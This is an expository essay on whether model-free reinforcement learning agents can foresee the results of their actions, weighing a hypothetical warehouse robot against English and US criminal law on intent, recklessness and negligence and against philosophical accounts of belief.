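# Whether a model-free learned policy can foresee the consequences of its actions

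## Model-free learning and the question of foresight

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, control robots and choose advertisements for web pages. Much of it is model-free, meaning that nobody gives the program a description of how its surroundings respond to its actions, and the training procedure does not build one. Such a program can become very good at its task and still hurt people while performing it. In criminal law, liability for a harmful result often depends on whether the actor foresaw it, meaning whether the actor itself expected, when it acted, that the result would or might follow. It is not obvious whether a program that has only learned which actions earn reward can foresee results in this sense.

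The learner, or *agent*, interacts with its environment in steps. At each step, the environment is in some *state* (for example, where a robot stands and who is near it), the agent takes an *action*, the state changes, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that maps the agent's situation to its action. The *transition function*, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. A *value function* estimates the total reward the agent can expect from a state, or from an action in a state. Later rewards usually count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with a discount of 0.99 per step, which makes a reward of 1 worth about 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

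A *world model* approximates the transition function well enough to predict the effects of actions. Model-based methods use a world model, which designers either specify or train on recorded experience, to evaluate actions before the agent takes them. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes model-free methods as learning policies or value functions directly from experience, without an explicit predictive model. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides model-free methods into value-based methods, which estimate values and derive the policy from them, and policy optimization methods, which adjust the policy itself to increase reward.

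### A warehouse robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a warehouse by one of two routes. A short aisle earns a reward of 10. A detour takes longer and earns 8. People work in the short aisle, and on 20% of its trips there the robot injures one of them. Each trip involves a single choice, so a very simple learning rule will do:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the stored estimate for the route just taken, r is the reward just received, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the estimate. With α at 0.1 and Q starting at 0, a reward of 10 moves the estimate to 1, a second moves it to 1.9, and after fifty trips it is about 9.95. The robot tries both routes for a while, then settles on the one with the higher estimate.

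If the designers don't penalize injuries, every trip down the short aisle returns 10, whether or not someone is hurt. The robot's estimates settle at 10 and 8. After a thousand such trips, its memory would contain those two numbers and no record of about two hundred injured workers. Researchers call a one-step choice like this a bandit problem, which *Reinforcement Learning* defines as one where the agent's actions affect its rewards but not the state of the world. This description leaves out injuries unless the designers include them in the reward.

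If each injury now subtracts 5 from the reward, a harmless trip still returns 10, a trip with an injury returns 5, and the average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. The update rule moves the estimate to this average without anyone computing it. At an estimate of 9, a harmless trip raises the estimate by 0.1 and an injury lowers it by 0.4. Harmless trips are four times as common, so these changes cancel out on average. The robot keeps using the short aisle because 9 is still higher than the detour's 8. It would switch to the detour only if the penalty for an injury exceeded 10.

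This second robot would have ended up with exactly the same number in many other warehouses, so the number does not show that the robot weighed the injuries and decided to accept them.

| What can go wrong in the short aisle | Cost in reward | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Injury on 20% of trips | 0 | 10 |
| Injury on 20% of trips | 5 | 9 |
| Dented parcel on 50% of trips | 2 | 9 |
| Short delay on every trip | 1 | 9 |

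A value merges different outcomes into one number, so nobody can tell from a 9 alone whether a worker, a parcel or the timetable is at risk. A more elaborate learner might store the whole distribution of past rewards. That would distinguish the steady delay from the risk of an injury, but not an injury from a toppled shelf with the same penalty and frequency.

An outsider who already knew the reward function, and knew that injury was the only possible mishap, could infer the risk of injury from the learned value. The value has dropped by 1 and an injury subtracts 5, so the risk must be 20%. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) develops this kind of inference into a general method for extracting a world model from learned values. The method needs the reward function as an input, but the robot's memory contains neither that function nor a list of possible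 mishaps. If the penalty for injury is zero, even the outsider cannot infer the risk, because the value is 10 at any rate of injury.

In longer tasks, the update also uses the next state. Q-learning, a common rule for these tasks, replaces r in the update with r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where γ is the discount and max Q(s′, a′) is the best estimate stored for the next state. The learner uses the next state to look up that estimate, folds it into the old one, and keeps no record of which state it was. Letcher and colleagues illustrate this loss of information with a maze that has one rewarded exit. The best achievable value of a square is γ raised to the power of its distance from the exit, so the values show whether a move brings the agent closer. But where several squares are equally far from the exit, the values do not show which one the move leads to. Different worlds can produce identical values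 and identical best policies, which is called *value equivalence*.

Researchers who study animal learning describe the loss in similar terms. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) write in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that model-free learning "discards information about the specific outcomes of actions". *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a neuroscience review, calls model-free control "fundamentally retrospective" because its stored values summarise past rewards and can change only through new experience.

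A model-based robot would instead record what followed each choice, say 200 injuries in 1,000 trips, and compute values from that record when it needed them. If the designers raised the penalty for an injury from 5 to 15, it could immediately calculate that the short aisle was now worth 7 and switch to the detour. The model-free robot would keep using its stored value of 9. Harmless trips still return 10 and can only raise that value, so it cannot fall until the robot has injured another worker.

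The tally helps only if the robot's description of the state includes the worker. Some systems that count as model-based, including DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, also learn what Letcher and colleagues class as value-equivalent models. These models have to get the values right but need not reproduce the world in any other respect, so they could omit an injury that doesn't affect the reward as easily as the number 10 does.

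### Training method and trained network

So far the robot has stored its values in a lookup table with one entry for each choice, and it is easy to see what a table leaves out. Most systems of practical interest use deep neural networks instead. Calling such a network "model-free" describes how engineers trained it but doesn't establish what it learned to represent, and arguments about machine foresight often confuse the two.

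*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies an algorithm as model-free if it needs substantially less memory than a full model would take up, however much data it processes. For a warehouse with 1,000 states and 4 actions, a table of values has 4,000 entries. That is too small to hold the full transition function, which has 4 million entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state. But engineers can use the same model-free update to train a network with ten million weights, which has enough capacity to store the transition function twice. One has to examine the network to find out whether it has stored anything of the kind.

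*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) notes that designers of a model-based system know where its model is and how it learns, because they chose both. Model-free networks have no component designed as a model, yet researchers have reported what look like internal maps in agents trained to navigate. Good performance does not establish whether a network has a model. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program had a model of the game.

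In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent with PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 for each point of health. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took saved game states, added or removed the diamond and the pickaxe while holding the rest fixed, and recorded the value network's estimate of future reward for each version. In 95.61% of cases, the state with both had the highest estimate. A network that had merely associated diamonds with reward would have raised its estimate whenever a diamond was in view, with or without the pickaxe. The figure was 87.67% in a similar test with iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, and 99.31% in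 one with ripe and unripe plants.

Crafter generates a new map for every episode, so the network could not have produced these results by memorizing situations. It must have learned some general relationship between pickaxes and diamonds. It is less clear whether this means it predicts consequences. A diamond is worth more to a player who can mine it, so any accurate value function will pass the test, including one that computes "diamond plus pickaxe is good" and represents nothing about what happens next. PPO also uses the value network to help train the policy, but the policy does not use it to choose actions.

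Everything these tests covered also affects reward, and one further finding shows how closely the agent followed the reward function. In 10,000 evaluation episodes, 69.0% ended with the agent walking into lava. The agent lost points when its health fell but not when it died in lava, and once it had collected most of the achievements, it had little left to gain by staying alive. The value network's estimate was negative for 71.84% of the states just before the agent stepped in. Naderi and colleagues write of depression and suicide, but a plainer description is that the agent had learned to stop playing when further play was likely to lose points. When they added a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour disappeared.

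Claims about "world models" also differ in what they cover. Li and colleagues define a world model as a representation of only the current state of the world, and leave the effects of actions to future work. By that definition, a warehouse robot could have a world model if its network represented just the floor plan and each worker's position. To foresee an injury, the network would also have to represent what would happen to a worker if the robot entered the aisle.

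### Side effects and the actor's own expectation

This matters legally because recklessness and oblique intent both depend on what the particular actor expected. Recklessness is, roughly, unreasonably taking a risk one is aware of. Oblique intent covers a result that the actor did not aim at but foresaw as virtually certain. The robot's 20% risk would raise a question of recklessness, while oblique intent would require an aisle where nearly every trip hurt somebody. Both categories usually concern side effects, which are results that are neither the actor's aim nor a means to it. Negligence is easier to apply to a machine because it measures conduct against that of a hypothetical reasonable actor, and some lawyers favour it for algorithms.

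Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, write that when a model-free agent changes the world by acting, it "cannot predict what that change might be". They nevertheless argue that it can act with intent. They use a definition from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, who holds that an agent intends a result if it wants the result, believes that its action might bring the result about, and acts because of that belief. Reward can stand in for wanting. Training made the action more probable because the action tended to produce the rewarded result, so the trained policy might count as acting on a belief that the action tends to produce that result. Ashton and Franklin concede that this may stretch the notion of belief too far.

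Even if one accepts the stretch, it works for the parcel, because training favoured the short aisle for its quick deliveries, but not for the worker. If injuries carried no penalty, the robot would have learned the same policy in an empty aisle, so nothing in the policy exists because of the injuries or can be treated as a belief about them. If injuries carried a penalty of 5, they did shape what the robot learned, but their only trace is a value of 9 where there might have been a 10. The robot is then like a driver who remembers only that a road is slightly worse than it looks, with no idea why, and who is therefore not aware of a risk to pedestrians.

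Reward training, then, gives a policy least reason to represent the results that recklessness and oblique intent mostly concern. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes model-free policies in general as more tightly coupled to their training reward than systems with a world model. An injury may still affect reward, though only as a delay, if the injured worker blocks the aisle and holds up the next delivery. A network might also represent people and their movements because it needs to steer around them, and that representation could carry information about injuries that the reward does not require. Results that serve as a means to reward are different, because the reward itself favours them. In Ashton and Franklin's example, a recommender system alters its users' preferences because altered preferences keep them engaged.

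The label "model-free" does not settle whether a given network foresees a given side effect, so other evidence is needed, some of it mathematical. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to long, multi-step goals must have learned a world model, and Letcher and colleagues prove that values learned for a rich enough set of goals determine a single world model. The robot is very far from meeting those conditions, because it has one goal and its reward does not count the injury. Behavioural tests change what an outcome is worth, or how actions lead to it, and check whether the agent adjusts before it has had new experience. They need careful design, because Akam and colleagues showed in simulation that purely model-free strategies can look model-based. Researchers can also look inside a network for the prediction itself, then alter it to see whether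 behaviour changes accordingly. This approach has found signs of planning in model-free agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban. Records of real incidents are closest to the evidence a court would have, but they mostly document what a system did, and a warehouse injury looks the same whether or not anything in the robot represented it beforehand.

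## What criminal law counts as foreseeing a result

How strongly a person expected a result can decide which crime he has committed. A man who starts a fatal fire may be guilty of murder if he foresaw a death as virtually certain, but guilty only of manslaughter if he foresaw no more than a risk of one. English judges have argued for decades about how certain the person must be, and about whether someone can foresee a result without thinking of it.

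### Oblique intent

Ransford Nedrick had a grudge against Viola Foreshaw. Early one morning in July 1984, he poured paraffin through her letterbox and set it alight, and her twelve-year-old son Lloyd died in the fire. Nedrick told the police that he had only wanted to wake her up and frighten her. If so, Lloyd's death was a side effect, because Nedrick neither aimed at it nor needed it to frighten anyone. The trial judge told the jury that Nedrick was guilty of murder if he knew that serious injury to somebody in the house was "highly probable", and they convicted him.

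In *R v Nedrick* (1986), the Court of Appeal held that this was the wrong test and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. It also wrote a model direction for the rare cases in which a defendant does something obviously dangerous without wanting to hurt anyone. Jurors may infer an intention to kill or seriously injure only if they are sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this. A jury convinced that the fire was bound to kill someone would still have to acquit Nedrick of murder if it thought he might not have realised this.

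The judges borrowed an example from an earlier case, *R v Moloney* (1985), to explain how a person can intend something he does not want. A man at London Airport boards a plane he knows is going to Manchester to escape pursuit. Manchester may be the last place he wants to be, but he intends to go there.

The leading case is now *R v Woollin* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge first gave the jury the *Nedrick* direction, but later told them they could convict Woollin of murder if he must have realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The jury convicted him of murder, but the House of Lords substituted a conviction for manslaughter.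 Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, held that the judge's phrase had blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and so between murder and manslaughter.

Earlier judges had tried lower thresholds. In *R v Hyam* (1975), another case of arson at a house, three Law Lords upheld a murder conviction but required different degrees of foresight: that serious harm was highly probable, that it was probable, or that there was a serious risk of it. Lord Steyn preferred virtual certainty because it was simple and clear, and he accepted that it would exclude some killings. A terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team might escape a murder conviction, because he may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. A jury could still convict him of manslaughter, which can carry a life sentence.

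Lawyers still disagree about whether foresight of a virtual certainty is a kind of intention or only evidence of one. In *Moloney*, Lord Bridge said that foresight belongs to the law of evidence, and the Court of Appeal followed him in *Nedrick*, describing it as a fact from which jurors "may find it easy to infer" intention. Lord Steyn's speech supports both readings. He wrote that under the *Nedrick* direction "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", which makes foresight sufficient for intention. But the direction only makes this foresight necessary, so jurors who find that the defendant had it may still decline to find intention. In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal treated the direction as a rule of evidence but said that the two readings differ very little in practice.

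If foresight is only evidence of intention, a court would have to find both that a machine foresaw a result and that it intended it. On either reading, a defendant who neither aimed at a result nor foresaw it did not intend it.

### Recklessness

Recklessness covers risks well short of certainty. In *R v Cunningham* (1957), a man tore a gas meter off a wall to steal the coins inside, and the escaping gas partly asphyxiated a woman in the house next door. The offence required him to have acted "maliciously", which the trial judge told the jury meant "wickedly". The appeal court quashed the conviction. As Crosby (2008) recounts in *Recklessness*, the court adopted a definition under which the accused must have foreseen "that the particular kind of harm might be done" and gone ahead anyway. A thief who wrenches out a gas meter almost certainly expects to damage the pipe, but he may not expect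 anybody to breathe the gas.

The Criminal Damage Act 1971 used the word "reckless" in place of "maliciously" for damage to property, and judges at first understood it in the *Cunningham* sense. The House of Lords broadened its meaning in 1981 in *Commissioner of Police v Caldwell*. Caldwell had set fire to a hotel while drunk, and claimed it had not occurred to him that he might endanger anyone's life. Lord Diplock held that a person was reckless if he created an obvious risk of damage and either recognised the risk and carried on, or gave it no thought at all.

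"Obvious" meant obvious to an ordinary prudent person, who might notice things the defendant could not. R. A. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), describes the case of a fourteen-year-old girl of limited intelligence who destroyed a shed by lighting a fire in it. The judges reluctantly held that she could be reckless even if she would not have recognised the danger had she thought about it.

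The *Caldwell* test also did not seem to cover someone who considered the matter and wrongly concluded that there was no risk. A martial arts expert called Shimmen tried to use this gap after he aimed a kick to stop two inches short of a shop window and broke the glass. The court rejected his defence because he believed only that he had eliminated "as much risk as possible". As Duff points out, someone who believes this still believes that there is some risk, and showing off to friends is a poor reason for taking it.

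The House of Lords overruled *Caldwell* in *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop, thrown them under a plastic dustbin and left. The fire spread to the shop and the adjoining buildings and did about £1 million of damage. Both sides at trial accepted that neither boy had realised there was any risk of this. The judge followed *Caldwell* and told the jury to assess the risk as a reasonable man would see it, making no allowance for the boys' age, and the jury convicted them.

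The Law Lords quashed the convictions. The Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, a page of law reports that includes the case, summarises their reasons. A person who does not perceive a risk may be stupid or lack imagination, but neither failing should expose him to conviction for a serious crime. A person is now reckless about a result if:

1. he is aware of a risk that it will occur; and
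2. it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk.

Awareness is a subjective test, but whether the risk was reasonable does not depend on the defendant's own opinion. Duff explains that it depends on the size of the risk, the seriousness of the harm and the value of what the person is trying to do. A surgeon may reasonably perform a very dangerous operation if it gives the patient the best chance of survival. A person can be reckless even if they regret the risk and sincerely hope that nobody gets hurt. Few jurors would think a faster delivery justified a 20% chance of injuring a worker, so the warehouse robot's case would depend almost entirely on whether it was aware of the risk.

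Many US legislatures have drawn on the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, published in 1962 as a template for criminal statutes. Section 2.02, its main provision on states of mind, distinguishes acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. According to the law review article *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), the culpability provisions are the part of the Code that has most influenced American criminal law. New Jersey, for example, has enacted very similar definitions (Justia, *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes*).

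| Standard | What the actor must have expected |
|---|---|
| Oblique intent, *Woollin* | The result was virtually certain |
| Knowingly, Model Penal Code | The conduct was practically certain to cause the result |
| Recklessly, *R v G* | There was a risk of the result (and taking it was unreasonable) |
| Recklessly, Model Penal Code | There was a substantial risk of the result (and taking it was unjustifiable and a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct) |
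| Negligently, Model Penal Code | Nothing, if the actor should have been aware of such a risk |

The Model Penal Code defines "intentionally" as purposely and treats knowingly causing a result as a separate category, so American courts that apply it do not need to decide whether foresight is a form of intention. The Code's definition of recklessness also requires that the actor "consciously" disregard the risk, and the word "consciously" does not appear in the English test.

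### Whether awareness must be a conscious thought

People often do dangerous things without thinking about the danger. A driver who takes a familiar bend too fast may know that the bend is dangerous but be thinking about dinner. If foresight requires thinking of the danger at that moment, this driver did not foresee an accident, and it is hard to say what would count as foresight in a neural network. If stored knowledge of the danger is enough, researchers can test a network for it.

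The House of Lords recorded that the trial judge in *Woollin* told the jury to consider whether Woollin foresaw serious injury "in the second before or at the time of throwing". The defence was that Woollin had not given the consequences a moment's thought. If that might be true, the judge said, jurors could readily conclude that Woollin had not appreciated that serious harm would result. The next day the judge went further and told them to acquit Woollin of murder if they thought he had given no thought to the consequences.

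Under these directions, a person who does not think of a result does not foresee it. Their authority on this point is limited. The appeal was about the phrase "substantial risk", so the Law Lords did not have to decide whether a father who knows how fragile babies are can foresee an injury without thinking about it.

In recklessness cases, judges have been less willing to accept that a defendant didn't think. In *R v Parker* (1977), a man in a temper slammed down the receiver of a public telephone and broke it. He said it had not occurred to him that he might damage it. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction, holding that he had closed his mind to an obvious risk. Two years later, in *R v Stephenson*, the same court held that appreciation of the risk must have entered the defendant's mind, even if, in words that Crosby quotes, he had "suppressed it or driven it out".

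It is not clear what closing one's mind involves. A person who pushes a thought away must have had it, however briefly. But the judges in *Parker* did not identify a moment when the defendant had the thought, and they may have meant that an adult who smashes a receiver down knows what he is doing to it, whether or not he puts this into words. If so, awareness includes knowledge the person is not attending to.

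English law kept this idea after *Caldwell* was overruled. Stark (2019), in *The Reasonableness in Recklessness*, describes current English law as requiring a defendant to believe that the risk exists or to "close his mind" to it. In *Booth v Crown Prosecution Service*, a pedestrian ran across a street without looking and collided with a car, damaging it. Magistrates convicted him of criminal damage, and the High Court upheld the conviction on the basis that he knew the dangers of running into a road and had put them out of his mind.

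Duff argues that the search for a passing thought rests on a mistaken picture of the mind. A person could idly think the words "this might kill someone" without believing them. And a competent driver knows her speed, the state of the road and the position of the cars around her without silently describing them to herself. Duff distinguishes latent knowledge, which a person has even when not using it, from actual knowledge, which is guiding what she thinks or does. A driver has latent knowledge of sharp bends even while asleep, and it becomes actual when she slows down for one.

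Duff holds that actual knowledge shows in how people act and react. A person who is aware of a risk could tell an observer about it without having to stop and work it out, and would not be surprised if the harm occurred. Duff contrasts two sincere answers Caldwell might have given if someone had asked him, as he lit the fire, whether he realised that he could kill somebody, "Of course I do" and "Good heavens, I didn't notice that". Nobody asked, and Duff doubts that the evidence could show which answer he would have given.

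This part of Duff's account would be fairly easy to extend to machines, because it depends on behaviour rather than an inner voice. But Duff also argues that someone can be reckless without being aware of the risk. His example is a bridegroom who misses his own wedding because he is in the pub and has forgotten about it. The bride could rightly reject this excuse, because a man who cared about her could not have forgotten. Duff calls this attitude practical indifference. He finds it in a Scottish case in which a robber called Miller killed his victim by hitting him on the head with a piece of wood. Duff argues that if Miller failed to notice that the blow could be fatal, it could only have been because he cared nothing for the man's life.

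Not every oversight shows such indifference. A sailor called Faulkner lit a match to see by while stealing rum from his ship's spirit room, and burned down the ship. Duff calls this gross negligence. Faulkner was intent on the theft, and since the fire endangered his own life too, it is easy to believe that he overlooked the danger without being indifferent to it.

Duff's argument about practical indifference assumes that Miller would have noticed the risk if he had cared. Miller had the general knowledge to see what a heavy blow to the head could do, but he failed to apply it. If the warehouse robot has no information from which it could predict an injury, its failure to predict one does not show indifference in Duff's sense, even though its reward takes no account of injuries. Duff's account is also difficult to use in English law since *R v G*, because the defendant must now have been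 aware of the risk. A defender of that requirement could add that a person has to notice a danger before he can treat it as a reason to stop.

Findlay Stark keeps the requirement of awareness but does not require conscious thought. Sarch (2017), in *Review of Findlay Stark, Culpable Carelessness*, explains that Stark equates awareness of a risk with believing that it exists, and takes a dispositional view of belief. On this view, believing something means having a range of tendencies, such as agreeing with it if asked and acting as if it were true. People keep many of these tendencies while thinking about something else, and if they keep enough of them, they still have the belief.

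Stark also requires the belief to be about a specific, substantial risk that comes with what the person is doing. The test in *R v Murphy*, a 1980 reckless driving case that Duff discusses, was broader, because the court accepted knowledge of "risks in general" that the driver could have called on. A driver may know that speeding causes accidents and still not believe that she is going too fast for the next bend.

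Sarch agrees that awareness of a risk requires belief, and that the belief may be latent, but objects that a person cannot be aware of a risk that does not exist. Someone who wrongly believes that coffee after 4 p.m. is dangerous, and serves it to guests anyway, is not aware of a danger to them. Sarch would therefore require the belief to be true. Stark later proposed requiring it to be reasonable instead.

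Stark's argument helps clarify what a true belief about a risk would be. Suppose an arsonist sets fire to a house when there is a 10% chance that the neighbours are at home, and a 50% chance that the fire will kill them if they are. He is taking a 5% risk of killing them, even if they turn out to have been away. Similarly, a robot could correctly predict a 20% risk of injury on a trip even if the aisle turned out to be empty.

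The legal sources differ on whether foreseeing a result requires a conscious thought. The trial directions in *Woollin* come closest to requiring one, *Parker* and *Booth* can be read as requiring less, and Duff and Stark both argue that an unspoken belief is enough. Rapp, writing about American civil claims for damages in *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, doubts that the distinction between conscious and unconscious decisions is useful. He argues from research in behavioural economics and neuroeconomics that decisions about risk do not divide easily into the two kinds.

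### Liability without awareness

Negligence does not require awareness of the risk. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person is negligent if he should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and his failure to perceive it was a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take.

Theorists who want to show that negligent people deserve blame usually require something more. Duff would hold a person negligent only if she could have taken the care she failed to take. On Stark's account, as Sarch describes it, a negligent person could have recognised the risk from her perceptions and background beliefs, but fails to do so in circumstances that show too little concern for others. The robot's camera might supply an image of a worker in the aisle, but it is less clear what would supply the background belief that a heavy machine can break a leg.

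Wilful blindness still requires some awareness. The usual example is a courier who suspects that a suitcase contains drugs and takes care not to look inside. Under section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. The courier must therefore be aware that the suitcase very probably contains drugs. The rule lowers the level of certainty that counts as knowledge, but it applies only to existing facts, such as the contents of a suitcase. To know that an action will have a particular result, a person must still be aware that the result is practically certain. A robot built without a sensor for people would not be wilfully blind, though the engineers who left the sensor out might be.

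The rule in *R v G* does not protect people who failed to perceive a risk because they had voluntarily made themselves drunk. Similarly, under section 2.08 of the Model Penal Code, which Crosby quotes, if recklessness is enough for the offence, it does not matter that a drunk defendant was unaware of a risk he would have noticed sober. Crosby points out that this still depends on whether the particular defendant could have noticed the risk when sober. The defendant is blamed partly for the earlier decision to drink. Duff cites *R v Hardie*, in which a man took drugs that left him unable to appreciate the risk he was creating. He was reckless about that risk only if he had been reckless in taking the drugs. A trained policy did not choose its training, and it may have no equivalent of a sober state in which it would have noticed the risk.

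A defendant can also deny that he acted at all, a defence called automatism. A driver who has a seizure and hits a pedestrian does not need to argue about what he foresaw, because steering into the pedestrian was not his act. The *Model Penal Code* requires every offence to include a voluntary act or a failure to perform an act of which the person was capable. It excludes from voluntary acts reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep, unconsciousness or hypnosis, and any other movement that is not the product of the person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual".

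Habits therefore count as voluntary. Someone who drives the usual way to work without thinking has still acted voluntarily, so their defence would have to be that they did not foresee the result. This matters for model-free agents because neuroscientists often compare model-free learning to habit formation. The Code defines a person as a human being or, where relevant, a company or association, so it applies to robots only by analogy. On that analogy, a short circuit that jerked the robot into a worker would resemble a convulsion, while a policy that selected the short aisle as it had a thousand times before would be more like a habit.

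### Inferring foresight from conduct

Courts can't observe what a defendant foresaw, so they infer it from what he said and did and from how obvious the result was. For a few years, English law instead allowed them to treat a defendant as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person in his position would have foreseen. The House of Lords applied this rule in *DPP v Smith* (1961), where a man trying to avoid arrest drove off with a policeman clinging to his car, and the policeman died.

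Parliament reversed this in section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967. A jury does not have to conclude that a defendant foresaw a result merely because it was a natural and probable consequence of his actions. It must draw proper inferences from all the evidence to decide whether he did foresee it. Lord Steyn said in the House of Lords that the mental element of murder has since then clearly been a matter of "what was in the mind of the man accused of murder".

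The obviousness of a result is still evidence that the defendant foresaw it. In *R v Hancock and Shankland* (1986), two striking miners pushed a concrete block off a bridge and killed the driver of a taxi that was taking another miner to work. They said they meant only to block the road and frighten the passenger. Lord Scarman explained, in a passage the Court of Appeal quotes in *Nedrick*, that the more probable a consequence is, the more likely it is that the defendant foresaw it.

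This reasoning assumes that the defendant is like other people. Jurors know from their own lives that concrete is heavy and that cars pass under bridges, and they assume that an adult from the same society knows this too. The inference becomes less reliable the less the defendant resembles them. The boys in *R v G* were too young to see what an adult would have seen. Stephenson had schizophrenia and lit a fire inside a haystack to keep warm.

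All of these defendants had human senses and had learned about fire and falling objects much as jurors do. A trained policy may have learned about its surroundings only through a reward. If a human driver steers carefully around people, a jury can safely infer that she knows a collision would hurt them. The same skill in a network would not support that inference, because the network may have learned only that collisions make deliveries late.

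Vilares and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the Knowledge–Recklessness Distinction in the Human Brain*, tried to measure the state of mind more directly. Forty volunteers in a brain scanner decided whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint. Sometimes they knew that the suitcase contained contraband, and sometimes they knew only that there was a risk it did. A machine-learning program could predict from the brain images, with high accuracy, which situation a volunteer was in. Its accuracy depended on the size of the risks and on how much the volunteers knew about them.

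The researchers presented this as a proof of principle, and it is far from usable as court evidence. They controlled what the volunteers knew and scanned them while they were deciding, whereas nobody scans a defendant at the moment of the crime. The suitcase task also tested beliefs about an existing fact rather than about the result of an action. The volunteers were aware of the contraband or the risk in both situations, so the experiment distinguished two degrees of certainty. It did not try to distinguish people who were aware of a risk from people who had never noticed it. That distinction is harder to draw for a machine, although researchers can at least record everything that happens inside a network while it selects an action.

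### Four questions about foresight

To decide whether an actor foresaw a result, a court would need to answer four questions:

1. What result did the actor expect?
2. How likely did the actor think it was?
3. Was the expectation the actor's own?
4. Did the actor have it at the time of acting?

Suppose the company has a human driver operate the warehouse robot from another room, watching through its camera. Her pay matches the robot's original reward, which was 10 for the short aisle and 8 for the detour, with nothing deducted for injuries. The risk in the short aisle is still 20%.

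She must have expected that a person would, or at least could, be injured. It would not be enough to know that the short aisle tends to cause trouble, or that trips through it lead to complaints. If she has seen the robot run over a worker's foot, she has good reason to expect that it could happen again.

If she thinks about one trip in five will injure somebody, she is reckless each time she takes the aisle to earn the extra 2, but she does not foresee an injury on any particular trip as virtually certain. If she plans twenty trips and the risks are independent, however, the chance of at least one injury is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or nearly 99%. *Woollin* concerned a single throw and does not settle whether a court should assess each trip or the whole plan. If she thinks the risk is 1%, a court applying *R v G* would have to ask whether it was reasonable to take a risk of that size. If she honestly believes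 there is no risk, she is not reckless, though she may be negligent.

The safety manager may have a log of all the injuries, but his knowledge does not become hers merely because they work for the same company. If he never showed her the log and she has not noticed the injuries herself, he may have foreseen the next injury while she did not. Whether he is liable is a separate question.

She must also have had the expectation when she steered into the aisle. If she first learns of the injuries after her shift, she did not foresee them. On Duff's or Stark's account, she can foresee an injury without thinking about it as she turns the corner. She may have driven the route so often that she now listens to the radio as she drives, but she would say yes at once if asked whether the robot might hit a worker. The trial judge's approach in *Woollin* would give her lawyer a better argument that she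 had not foreseen anything on that trip.

A prosecutor would have plenty of evidence that the driver foresaw the result. The driver may have sounded the horn, slowed down near people or warned a colleague to keep clear. Even without such evidence, jurors would find it hard to believe that an adult who could see the aisle knew only what the robot had learned, which was that one route was worth a little more than the other.

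## When a system counts as believing something

Foreseeing an injury means believing, before acting, that an injury will or may follow. Duff and Stark both allow that such a belief can go unspoken, but they were writing about people, who are assumed to have beliefs. Whether a machine has beliefs depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some define belief only by what a system does, while others define it by what is inside the system.

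Two robots can help compare the answers. One is the warehouse robot with its table of two numbers. The other has a deep network instead of the table. It steers by camera, slows down around people and finds its own way through the aisle. Engineers trained it without a model. Late deliveries reduce its reward, but injuries themselves do not.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) describes a way of predicting what a system will do, which he calls the intentional stance. One treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively this way is a believer in the fullest sense. It has a particular belief if that belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour.

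Dennett's main argument is that the intentional stance picks out something real. Suppose a woman answers the telephone and says, "You're coming home early? You're bringing the boss to dinner? Pick up some wine." Anyone listening can predict that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian who could calculate the path of every particle would make the same prediction with far more work, and would not understand how the listener had made it. Dennett concludes that the Martian has missed a real pattern.

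One objection is that this makes everything a believer, even a lectern, which could be said to believe that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and to want to stay there. Dennett replies that this description tells us nothing new about the lectern. He does count a thermostat as a believer, though a very poor one. It has no concept of heat, and with different attachments the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As designers add senses and abilities, the device suits fewer surroundings, and its states come to be about something more specific. The warehouse robot's 9 is at the thermostat's end of this scale, because dented parcels could have produced the same number.

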